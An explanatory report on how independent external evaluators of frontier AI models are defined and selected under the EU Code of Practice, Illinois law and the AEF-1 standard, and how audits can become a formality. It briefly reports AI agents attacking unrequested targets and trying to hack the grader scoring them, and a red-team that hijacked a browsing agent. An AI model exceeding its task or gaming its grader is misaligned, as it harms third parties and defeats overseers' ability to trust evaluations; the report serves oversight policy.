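# Independence of External Experts in AI Risk Assessment, and How Audits Become a Formality

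## External experts in AI risk assessment and what independence means

An AI risk assessment is a structured attempt to determine what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is, and whether the precautions around the system are adequate. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, do most of this work themselves. They also bring in external evaluators, who are people or organisations outside the company that test its systems or review its safety claims. Legislators and the public want these outsiders because a developer has a large financial stake in the result. But an outsider acts as a check only to the extent that the developer does not steer what the outsider examines, concludes and publishes. People usually call this "independence", but they use the word to mean several different things.

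### What a risk assessment involves

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies the five stages of risk management used in established industries to frontier AI. In planning, an organisation defines the scope and decides how much risk it will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how severe each outcome is, evaluates the results against the criteria it set during planning, and mitigates the risk until it meets those criteria.

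Frontier developers usually work with a shorter version. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, describes two steps. In a capability assessment, the developer checks whether a model can do something dangerous enough to cross a threshold, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. If it can, the developer adds safeguards and does a mitigation assessment to check whether they work and whether the remaining risk is low enough to keep training the model or release it.

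External experts take part in AI risk assessment in four ways. The most familiar is capability testing, in which an evaluator gives the model tasks, in hacking or virology for instance, and measures how well it does. Another is red-teaming, in which experts look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or cause harm. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites on a user's behalf. Its staff found two security flaws and at first thought that no attacker could use them. They then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent had access to in that session and posed as the user on other websites.

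An outsider can also review a developer's risk report, sometimes without touching the model. In October 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The fourth type of outside assessment is an audit, which checks a company's claims or practices against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. For example, an auditor might examine whether a developer ran the tests that its safety policy requires before each release.

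AI risk assessment leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement. The Forum concedes that the field lacks technical standards for capability tests, which makes results from different assessors hard to compare. A tester decides which tasks to set, how hard to push the model and what counts as a worrying score. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Because measurements settle so little by themselves, an assessor who wants to please the developer can easily do so without writing anything false.

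### Who does the assessing

Assessors differ in how independent they are of the developer. Internal assessors are its employees. Contracted assessors are outsiders whose agreement with the developer determines what they can see and for how long, whether or not the developer pays them. Fully independent assessors need nothing from the developer, which does not choose or pay them and cannot cut off their access.

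There is a decent case for internal assessment. Employees have ready access to the relevant material, and in 2024 their methods were more mature than outsiders', according to *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. A software trade association told the agency that companies would look less hard for problems if they had to publish their self-assessments. The agency still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, since a company may be more forgiving of itself than an outsider would be.

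Full independence, on the other hand, is hard to come by for a model that the public cannot yet use. Anyone can sign up for a released model and probe it. To test one before release, an evaluator generally needs the developer's permission, and in 2025 that went for governments too: OpenAI described its arrangements with CAISI and its British counterpart as voluntary agreements. Most evaluators of unreleased models therefore belong in the contracted group, including nonprofits that refuse developers' money. There are only a few dozen such organisations worldwide, by an estimate that Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, gave NPR. The main names are these:

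- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit, measures how far AI systems can carry out AI research and other demanding work on their own.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies how models behave and looks for gaps in developers' own tests.
- SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, especially where the knowledge could help someone cause an outbreak.
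- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on standards for evaluating and auditing AI developers.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models and red-teams their safeguards.

### What outside assessment is for

A developer may want an outsider for reasons that have little to do with independence. The Frontier Model Forum names three purposes.

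Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, or consider whether the tests measure the right thing. For example, a quiz about pathogens may test general knowledge of microbiology but not the practical skill needed to make a weapon. The assessor may also check whether the results support the developer's conclusion that the model is safe. Robustness means testing the same safety claims with different methods that the assessor chooses, such as red-teaming. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks, as when a virologist helps design a test for internal use.

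The Forum lists "independence of judgment" among the features of any effective assessment, but specifically requires independence of method only for robustness. For supplementation, even the requirement for independent judgment could be looser. The virologist is doing a specialist's job for the developer, and it doesn't matter to outsiders who pays her as long as the developer does not later present her work as an outside check.

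Confirming a developer's results requires more independence than the word "confirming" suggests. An assessor who reruns the developer's tests uses the developer's methods by design, and so will miss whatever those methods miss. The assessor can still add a willingness to report that the results do not hold up, or that the developer's conclusion goes further than the results support. Confirmation therefore adds little if the developer can influence the assessor's verdict.

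### Independence in fact and in appearance

AI evaluators can borrow vocabulary from financial auditing, where auditors have debated independence for much longer. An expert is independent in fact if the party under assessment does not influence the expert's judgement, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would see no reason to doubt the expert's impartiality. An expert can have either kind of independence without the other. For example, an evaluator whose husband runs a developer's safety team may write an honest report about that developer, while an evaluator with no visible ties may soften a report in the hope of a job with the developer.

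Nobody can inspect an expert's state of mind, so rules on independence mostly deal with what others can see. They target conflicts of interest, meaning interests or relationships that could bias the expert's judgement, whether or not they do. The accounting profession's international ethics board, IESBA, publishes its rules in the *Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025). IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code* (2022) explains that an accountant must first identify threats to proper conduct, then decide whether each is at an acceptable level by asking what a "reasonable and informed third party" would think. The Australian code, which Dhillon quotes in a university textbook, treats appearance as a concern in its own right, covering circumstances that "could compromise, or could be perceived to compromise" an accountant's compliance.

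The code sorts threats into five kinds. Study guides for trainee accountants, such as aCOWtancy's *Threats to Ethical Behaviour*, define each kind. The AI examples here are invented.

| Threat | What it means | Example in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the expert's judgement | An evaluator hopes for another contract from the developer whose model it is testing |
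| Self-review | The expert must judge work that the expert or a colleague did earlier | A firm helps to design a developer's safeguards and later reports on whether they work |
| Advocacy | The expert promotes the client's position so far that objectivity suffers | An evaluator defends a developer's safety record before legislators, then audits that record |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the expert too sympathetic | An evaluator reviews a risk report that a former teammate wrote |
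| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure keeps the expert from acting objectively | A developer hints that a critical report would end the evaluator's access to new models |

A firm that has helped build a developer's tests is badly placed to tell the public that the tests are sound, because it would be reviewing its own work.

### Six questions about an evaluator

The accountants' list covers pressures on an expert's judgement more fully than access to information, partly because company law in many countries gives financial auditors a right to see the books. An AI evaluator usually has only the access the developer has agreed to. Even an impartial expert can find little without enough access, and a critical report changes nothing if it is shelved. Six questions cover both the pressures on judgement and these practical limits.

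1. Who selects the evaluator? A developer that chooses its own evaluators can pass over the strict ones. Experts raised this concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, CNA reported.
2. Who pays? Fees are the obvious case, but free computing power and other business between the two organisations also count.
3. What personal ties exist? These include past jobs, shares in the company, friendships and marriages, and also a common outlook on AI.
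4. Who controls access and scope? Somebody decides which version of the model the evaluator tests, which documents and staff are available, and how many days the work may take.
5. Who controls publication? A developer may hold a veto over the whole report, or only a right to redaction, the removal of confidential material before publication. Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control here, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, though both disputed parts of that account.
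6. Who checks the evaluator? An evaluator can be free of the developer's influence and still be careless or out of its depth.

An evaluator can have no financial or personal ties to a developer and still depend on it for access and permission to publish. Suppose a university laboratory agrees to test a developer's new model for biological risks. A charitable foundation pays for all the work, and nobody in the laboratory has worked for the developer or owns its shares. However, the developer allows only four days of testing, provides only the version of the model that refuses dangerous requests, and has a contract that forbids publication without its consent. The researchers find that the model sometimes gives usable advice on one difficult step in growing a virus. They have no time to test what else it would reveal if someone bypassed the refusals, and the developer doesn't let them publish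 even the one finding. On release day, the developer announces that independent experts tested the model for biological risks. The announcement is accurate, but readers will take it as reassurance from the laboratory, which gave none.

### Why the matter became urgent in autumn 2026

Outside evaluators had been used to working fast and from a distance. They often got 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR. Then a series of incidents occurred with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The best known happened in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that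 had nothing to do with their task, and they tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Anthropic competes directly with OpenAI, but the essay adds that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the July incident. They had six days on site in all and handed much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they themselves rated well below that of human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

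In the essay, dated 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work among a bank's employees. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that his company would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access.

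Disagreement about independence followed within a week. On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner and acknowledged, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture already had a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. The same day more than 100 AI researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wrote that, at a minimum, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. Those conditions address the second of the six questions and partly address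 the third, but an evaluator could meet them all and still have no say over what it sees.

AI companies nevertheless made more promises of external assessment. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that included audits and committed them to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. METR staff began working inside Anthropic in October. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, and presented them as part of its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of assessors but argued that the terms gave them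 less than the employee-like access Altman had promised. Also in November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legally requiring embedded evaluators, testing and auditing.

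## How laws and standards define an independent AI evaluator

The European Union and Illinois have each written rules defining when an outside assessor of AI systems is independent. California and Connecticut leave the decision to state agencies, which approve assessors that apply. Evaluators have also agreed on their own standard, AEF-1. The texts differ on how much money may pass between a developer and its assessor, and on who decides whether an assessor qualifies.

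The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons. A Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025, sets out one way to meet that duty, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the relevant part. Developers can sign the Code or show compliance by other means, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

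Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. The act requires frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a membership body for evaluators. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies each part.

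These three texts have the most to say about the six questions.

| Question | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | The developer, which explains its choice to the AI Office | The developer | No rule on selection |
| Who pays? | No rule on fees, but the evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer | The developer. The fee is the only financial interest allowed and cannot depend on the result | The developer may cover costs. The evaluator discloses this, and funding never depends on the result |
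| What personal ties exist? | "Suitable conflict of interest policies", with no list of ties | Conflict-of-interest screening | The evaluator discloses other conflicts of interest |
| Who controls access and scope? | The developer must provide "adequate" access, information, time and resources | The developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit | The evaluator chooses the methods, requests access and reports what it got |
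| Who controls publication? | The evaluator, within its duties of confidentiality | The law requires a public summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The evaluator writes the report. The developer can point out confidential business information |
| Who checks the evaluator? | The AI Office, mainly through the developer's own report | No licensing body | The evaluator declares its own compliance |

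### When the EU Code requires an outside evaluator

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model, in addition to their own staff's tests. This requirement applies to the full risk assessment, which a developer must finish before it puts a model on the market, but not to quicker tests during development. The developer must repeat the full assessment if something undermines its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, and generally every six months for its most capable models.

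The Code names four risks that every signatory has to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. It treats each risk separately, so a developer may need outside testing for one risk and be exempt for another.

There are two exemptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have been on the market before the Code came out, or have gone through the full assessment with a report to the AI Office. The developer also has to know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

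1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on simple benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, in safeguards for example, that would materially raise the risk.

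The idea is reasonable because when a developer releases a cheaper, weaker version of a model that outsiders have already tested, more outside testing would probably find little and would use the time of scarce evaluators. A model that clearly advances the state of the art should fail the second condition.

But the developer makes the comparison itself and sends the AI Office its justification. The reference model may never have been tested by outsiders if it went on sale before the Code existed. An exempt model can also later serve as the reference for its successor, since the Code's wording doesn't rule this out. Several small increases in risk could then add up to a large one without any outside evaluation, although the developer must allow a safety margin for measurement error each time. A developer that finds its model similar also doesn't have to give evaluators free access after release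 or, if the finding covers the model as a whole, publish a summary of its risk report.

The other exemption applies if the developer fails to appoint a qualified evaluator "despite using early search efforts". The Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and tell the AI Office how it met the exemption's conditions. It does not have to postpone the launch. The wording does not distinguish between a developer that found no competent evaluators and one whose terms competent evaluators rejected.

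### What "independent" and "qualified" mean in the Code

Appendix 3.5 uses "independent external" without explaining it, but the Code's glossary defines the term as covering a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also be "otherwise free from the Signatory's control in reaching conclusions and/or making recommendations", with the help of contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies.

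That is a fairly good definition of independence in fact, because it covers whether the developer can steer the conclusions. It is weaker on independence in appearance. The glossary does not mention former employees, shareholders or spouses, so whether those ties matter depends on the evaluator's conflict policy. The definition also covers only ties to the developer under assessment. An evaluator that depends on a competitor's money would have a motive to be harsh, and again only the conflict policy could guard against that.

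"Dependence" is hard to apply because an evaluator can receive a fee without depending on it, and the glossary gives no share of income at which dependence begins.

To count as "qualified", an evaluator must have expertise in the risk and experience testing models, have proper information security, and have agreed to protect any commercial secrets it will see. The last two requirements protect the developer. The Code gives examples of suitable backgrounds for testing teams, such as a relevant doctorate, the design of a widely used test, or three years' work in the field.

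When a developer reports to the AI Office, it must explain its choice of evaluator "based on the qualification criteria". The Code does not require it to explain why the evaluator counts as independent. This seems an odd gap, since the developer knows more than the AI Office about its dealings with the evaluator and could easily list them.

The Code is more specific about working conditions. Depending on the test, evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning, and results from earlier tests. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, about double the 10 to 14 days' notice that NPR reported as common. The developer may not store or analyse test runs without the evaluator's permission.

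The Code has different rules on publishing findings for evaluators who work before a model's release and those who work after it. For the first group, the developer gives any available reports to the AI Office in a way that lets the evaluators keep control over publication, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. Measure 3.5 covers evaluators who get free access once the model is on the market. The developer may not retaliate against them for publishing if they follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. This limit does not apply to evaluators who test the model before release, when a finding could still affect the decision to release it.

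### The AI Office's attempt to score independence

The AI Office began work on a more precise test in 2026. In June it invited experts to help develop requirements for evaluators whom developers engage under the Code, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). These requirements do not cover experts the Commission itself may appoint to examine a model, who fall under separate rules in the AI Act.

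The Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them met online on 15 July. The Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a 21 October report on the meeting, describes the response as positive, with some questions and concerns. Participants suggested clarifying the scoring system, including its criteria for financial and management independence. The Office said its position was its current view and may change as the field develops.

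The Commission also says on its page that evaluators should be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". If the AI Office scores evaluators by influence, its test will be stricter than the glossary's, which is about dependence. A developer that supplies 5% of an evaluator's income may have some influence over it, though few people would call the evaluator dependent.

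A score could help, since ties between evaluators and developers vary in strength. But the Office will have to decide whether a high mark for expertise can make up for a low mark for independence. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' own staff. If expertise can make up for a lack of independence, some of the evaluators with the closest ties will pass. Separate minimums would prevent this but leave fewer evaluators to choose from, so more developers might be able to use the exemption for those whose search for an evaluator fails.

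The AI Office has not yet decided how any of this applies to embedded evaluators. On 27 November it announced a workshop on this for January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about who could grade such evaluators, on what grounds a developer might redact or delay their reports, and whether they need extra safeguards. It mentions rotation of individual evaluators and cooling-off periods, which are usually waiting times before a person moves between a company and the body that assesses it.

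### Illinois: a clear rule about money

The first version of the Illinois bill was vague about who could be an auditor. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, told a committee on 13 May 2026 that he saw nothing to stop his "next-door neighbor" from being one, as CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports. Legislators then added amendments on who may carry out audits and what an audit should include.

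Under the Illinois bill, the auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other apart from payment for the audit, and that payment may not depend on the results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's briefing written before the bill became law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law has detailed requirements for screening conflicts of interest. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in AI safety.

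The financial test is much easier to apply than the EU's test of dependence. An auditor that owns shares in the developer fails it, and so, it seems, does one that also has a consulting contract with the developer. The rule does not deal with the audit fee itself. Even if the fee doesn't depend on this year's findings, the auditor can still worry about whether the developer will hire it again next year.

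The audit also covers less than the word "audit" may suggest. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on frontier AI frameworks. A framework is the developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risks, and it must address topics including risk assessment, cybersecurity, internal governance and the use of third-party evaluators (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The auditor therefore checks whether the developer follows its own plan, and could do much of that work from documents without testing a model. Skadden describes a somewhat wider audit that also covers the Act's other obligations and the developer's internal controls.

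Access to those documents is one of the law's strengths. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. After the audit, a summary and a redacted report become public within 30 days and also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to a fact sheet from Carahsoft, a technology supplier to government.

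Industry objected that the auditors would have too much discretion. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology trade association, told the committee that Illinois would be requiring private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety. The objection has some force because the law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which give much more guidance on gathering evidence than on what makes an AI safety plan adequate. The objection applies less to whether a developer ran the tests it promised, which an auditor can usually determine from the records.

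Kalkar and colleagues note that Illinois names no authority to approve auditors. The developer is the first to apply the independence test, when it chooses whom to hire. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

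### Laws that leave the decision to an agency

Several other American measures rely on an independent verification organisation (IVO), a body that government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Little is known about how these laws treat independence beyond who will decide on it. The table compares them with the EU and Illinois rules, and its American entries are based on Kalkar and colleagues.

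| Measure | Status | Must developers undergo outside assessment? | Who judges independence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In force for signatories | Yes, with two exemptions | The developer at first, then the AI Office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The law names no body |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency |
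| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | No, but AI auditors must register by 2029 | The same agency keeps the register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | No, companies volunteer | The Department of Consumer Protection |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | A bill, introduced in July 2026 | Yes, every six months for very large frontier developers | The Department of Commerce |

California's SB 813 lets an organisation become an official IVO if it shows "expertise, independence, and documented methods" for evaluating AI, but developers do not have to hire one. Illinois requires developers to use an independent assessor but has nobody to judge whether the assessor is independent. A developer could satisfy the Illinois rule by hiring an organisation that California has approved, although neither state requires this.

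Connecticut is running a pilot in which the state may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against state standards. Companies have a reason to volunteer because passing can give them "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which may help if they are sued. This legal benefit makes the IVOs' independence more important, because companies seeking it have an incentive to choose a lenient assessor over a strict one.

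The version of the FRONTIER AI Act that reached Congress in July would require independent verification organizations (IVOs), licensed through the Department of Commerce, to check twice a year that AI developers were reducing catastrophic risks. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

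Two other proposals treat independence differently. A bill in Ohio would license only organisations that are independent of the AI industry as a whole. That would exclude evaluators funded by a developer's competitors, but it could also exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft from June, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That would keep developers from intimidating evaluators with the threat of a lawsuit, but it would also prevent people harmed by an evaluator's carelessness from suing it.

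### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The laws mostly tell developers what to do. AEF-1 tells evaluators how to behave, whoever hires them and wherever they work. SecureBio groups its commitments under the standard's five headings:

1. Sufficient access and resources. SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one the public will get, with its tools and safeguards in place. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if somebody got around them. Its reports list the versions it had and state when access was too limited to judge something relevant.
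2. Conflicts of interest. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money for other assessments, and it discloses which applies. It refuses funding that depends on results and does not let a developer exercise organisational or financial control over its work.
3. Analytic autonomy. SecureBio decides on the methods and controls the analysis and the writing of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication so that they can identify confidential business information.
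4. Transparent methods and results. Reports describe the tests, the settings, the results and the period of access, and say how any shortage of access or time probably affected the conclusions.
5. Sensitive information. SecureBio withholds details that could help someone cause harm, as well as protected intellectual property. Developers have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it indicates whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

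The last commitment is particularly useful because readers otherwise can't tell whether a redacted paragraph contained a trade secret or the main result.

SecureBio also follows some practices that go beyond AEF-1. It keeps a private set of test tasks that no outside organisation sees, and compares a model's results on these with its results on shared tasks. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have been trained on them. Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so readers do not have to rely on the developer's summary of its findings.

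AEF-1 covers how an evaluator should reach and report a conclusion more thoroughly than the laws do, but it is not binding on developers. An evaluator given four days and a heavily safeguarded model can decline the job or complain in its report, but has no right to more time or a less restricted model. The standard also relies on evaluators to report honestly whether they followed it. SecureBio helped write the standard and reports on its own compliance, which evaluators would criticise a developer for doing.

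### The same evaluators under different rules

Two invented cases show how far the definitions diverge. The first is a laboratory of eight people that gets 70% of its income from one developer, all of it in fixed fees for audits. The second is a large consulting firm that earns a tiny fraction of its income from the developer it assesses, but also has a contract to sell that developer's products to other businesses. (Accenture has a deal of this sort with Anthropic.)

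Under the Illinois rule, the laboratory passes the financial test because it receives only payment for audits. The consulting firm appears to fail because its sales contract is a separate financial interest. The EU's definition seems to favor the consulting firm instead. The laboratory looks financially dependent because it could hardly survive without the developer. The consulting firm has a good claim to financial independence because losing the developer's business would barely affect it. Any objection to the sales contract would have to come from the firm's conflict-of-interest policy. Under AEF-1, both would have to disclose their ties, and the laboratory would also have to argue that getting 70% of its income from the developer does not amount to financial control.

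Each rule addresses a real problem. Small evaluators can be afraid to lose a client, and large firms may want to protect business that is worth more than the assessment. A rule that combined the two tests would cover both cases, but it would also disqualify many of the organisations that now do this work, unless they found other funding.

### Degrees of independence in functional safety

Apart from the AI Office's proposed scores, these texts treat independence as something an assessor either has or lacks. Engineers who do functional safety assessments think of it in degrees. They assess systems that must work correctly to prevent accidents, such as railway signals and industrial shutdown systems. The field's main international standard is IEC 61508.

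The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012), a British professional guide, lists three levels of independence for assessors: an independent person, department or organisation. More critical systems usually need a higher level. The guide refers readers to standards such as IEC 61508 for the level a given system needs. The minimum in that standard rises from an independent person, where the worst outcome is a minor injury, to an independent organisation, where a failure could kill very many people.

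The guide also has rules that would be useful at any level. Everyone on the assessment, including subcontractors, should declare and justify their independence in writing, and tell the client in writing if a conflict arises later. An assessor may give general advice, such as how to interpret a standard, but should not recommend a design or a specific way to reduce a hazard, because it would then be assessing the result of its own advice. AI evaluators often face this problem, since a red-teamer who finds a weakness will naturally be asked how to fix it and may then test the fix.

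A graded scheme for AI might let a separate team inside the company assess a customer service chatbot, but require an outside organisation with no other business with the developer to assess a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Grading would save scarce evaluators for the work where they matter most. Kalkar and colleagues make a related argument that whether a system needs an IVO at all depends on its use. The same model can draft emails and screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs independent verification.

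For frontier models the gain would be smaller. The laws are about catastrophic risks, so nearly every model they cover would belong at the top level. In functional safety that level is "independent organisation", which doesn't distinguish the eight-person laboratory from the consulting firm.

It is also difficult to decide who should set the required level of independence. Before an assessor arrives, an engineer can often work out what would happen if a railway signal failed. With a new AI model, how severe the harm could be is a large part of what the evaluator is supposed to find out. If the developer's first estimate determined how independent the evaluator had to be, a developer that underestimated the danger would also get a weaker check. The EU's exemption for similarly safe models already has this weakness, since it depends on the developer's own comparison. Illinois avoids it with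 a revenue threshold, which anyone can verify from the accounts, but revenue is a poor indicator of what a model can do.

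## How a vague requirement for outside experts becomes a formality

The Illinois law and the EU Code both address who counts as independent. Many promises of outside assessment don't, so a company can keep its promise, without anyone being dishonest, through an assessment that had little chance of finding anything. The result is a performative audit, which satisfies a requirement on paper but could not have revealed or changed anything important.

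### Five steps from requirement to endorsement

Suppose a law tells AI developers to "involve external experts in assessing severe risks, where appropriate", and a developer is six weeks from releasing a new model.

1. Legislators chose the open wording, perhaps because they could agree on nothing tighter. They left out a trigger, meaning a statement of which models or risks make outside expertise appropriate, and they left out a definition of an expert.
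2. The developer's lawyers interpret the words. They decide that outside experts are appropriate for biological weapons but not for loss of control, which the company's own staff understand better than anyone. Nobody outside the company sees this reasoning, because the law doesn't oblige the company to send it to someone who could reject it.
3. A manager looks for an expert. She calls a microbiologist who has advised the company before and happens to be free next week, and asks him to spend two days looking over the company's test questions. A bigger job would delay the release. The law has no rule on selection and no minimum for time, access or scope.
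4. The company writes in its release report that it "consulted independent experts on biological risk". The microbiologist had told the manager that the questions were sound, but that he would also want to watch the model coach a beginner through real laboratory work. The law doesn't require the company to publish his conclusions, list what he did not examine or explain what it did about his advice.
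5. A journalist reports that outside experts vetted the model, and a hospital that is thinking of buying it takes comfort from the article. Nobody has a duty to correct them, and the microbiologist's contract may forbid him to try. The law doesn't say how a company may use an expert's name, or how much assurance two days' work can support.

Everything the company wrote was true, and the microbiologist may have improved its tests. Tightening the rule at a single step would not have prevented the outcome. If the law had required an expert with 30 years' experience, for example, the manager could still have brought in the same microbiologist for two days.

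### Why organisations comply on paper

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this pattern in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt a department or procedure because regulators, funders and the public expect a respectable organisation to have one. Having it brings legitimacy whether or not it helps with the work. If it gets in the way, the organisation "decouples" the procedure from the work, keeping the procedure for show while staff carry on much as before. The organisation also discourages close inspection, since an inspector might notice the gap between the two.

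If this theory holds for AI, developers will adopt outside evaluation at about the same time and in much the same form, whatever risks their own models pose, and will keep evaluators out of release decisions. Evidence would count against the theory if it showed that developers of more dangerous models commissioned far more outside scrutiny than others, or that evaluators' findings regularly delayed launches.

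The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave little detail on what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Lauren Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to study when they set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules. She argued that employers create such visible symbols of compliance when a law is ambiguous, deals more with procedures than results, and is weakly enforced, and that in doing so they help decide what the law means. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) later reported that federal judges had increasingly accepted the mere existence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, without asking whether they worked.

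For AI, Edelman's theory predicts that companies will define "independent evaluation" through their early practice, and that lawmakers and courts will then adopt that definition. It would be evidence against the theory if regulators wrote a demanding definition first, or if judges asked what the evaluators had found.

Edelman thought that symbols could sometimes have real effects, and there is evidence that some do. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied three decades of data from 708 American workplaces. They found that making particular people or committees responsible for increasing the share of women and Black people in management did considerably more to raise it than diversity training, which had little effect.

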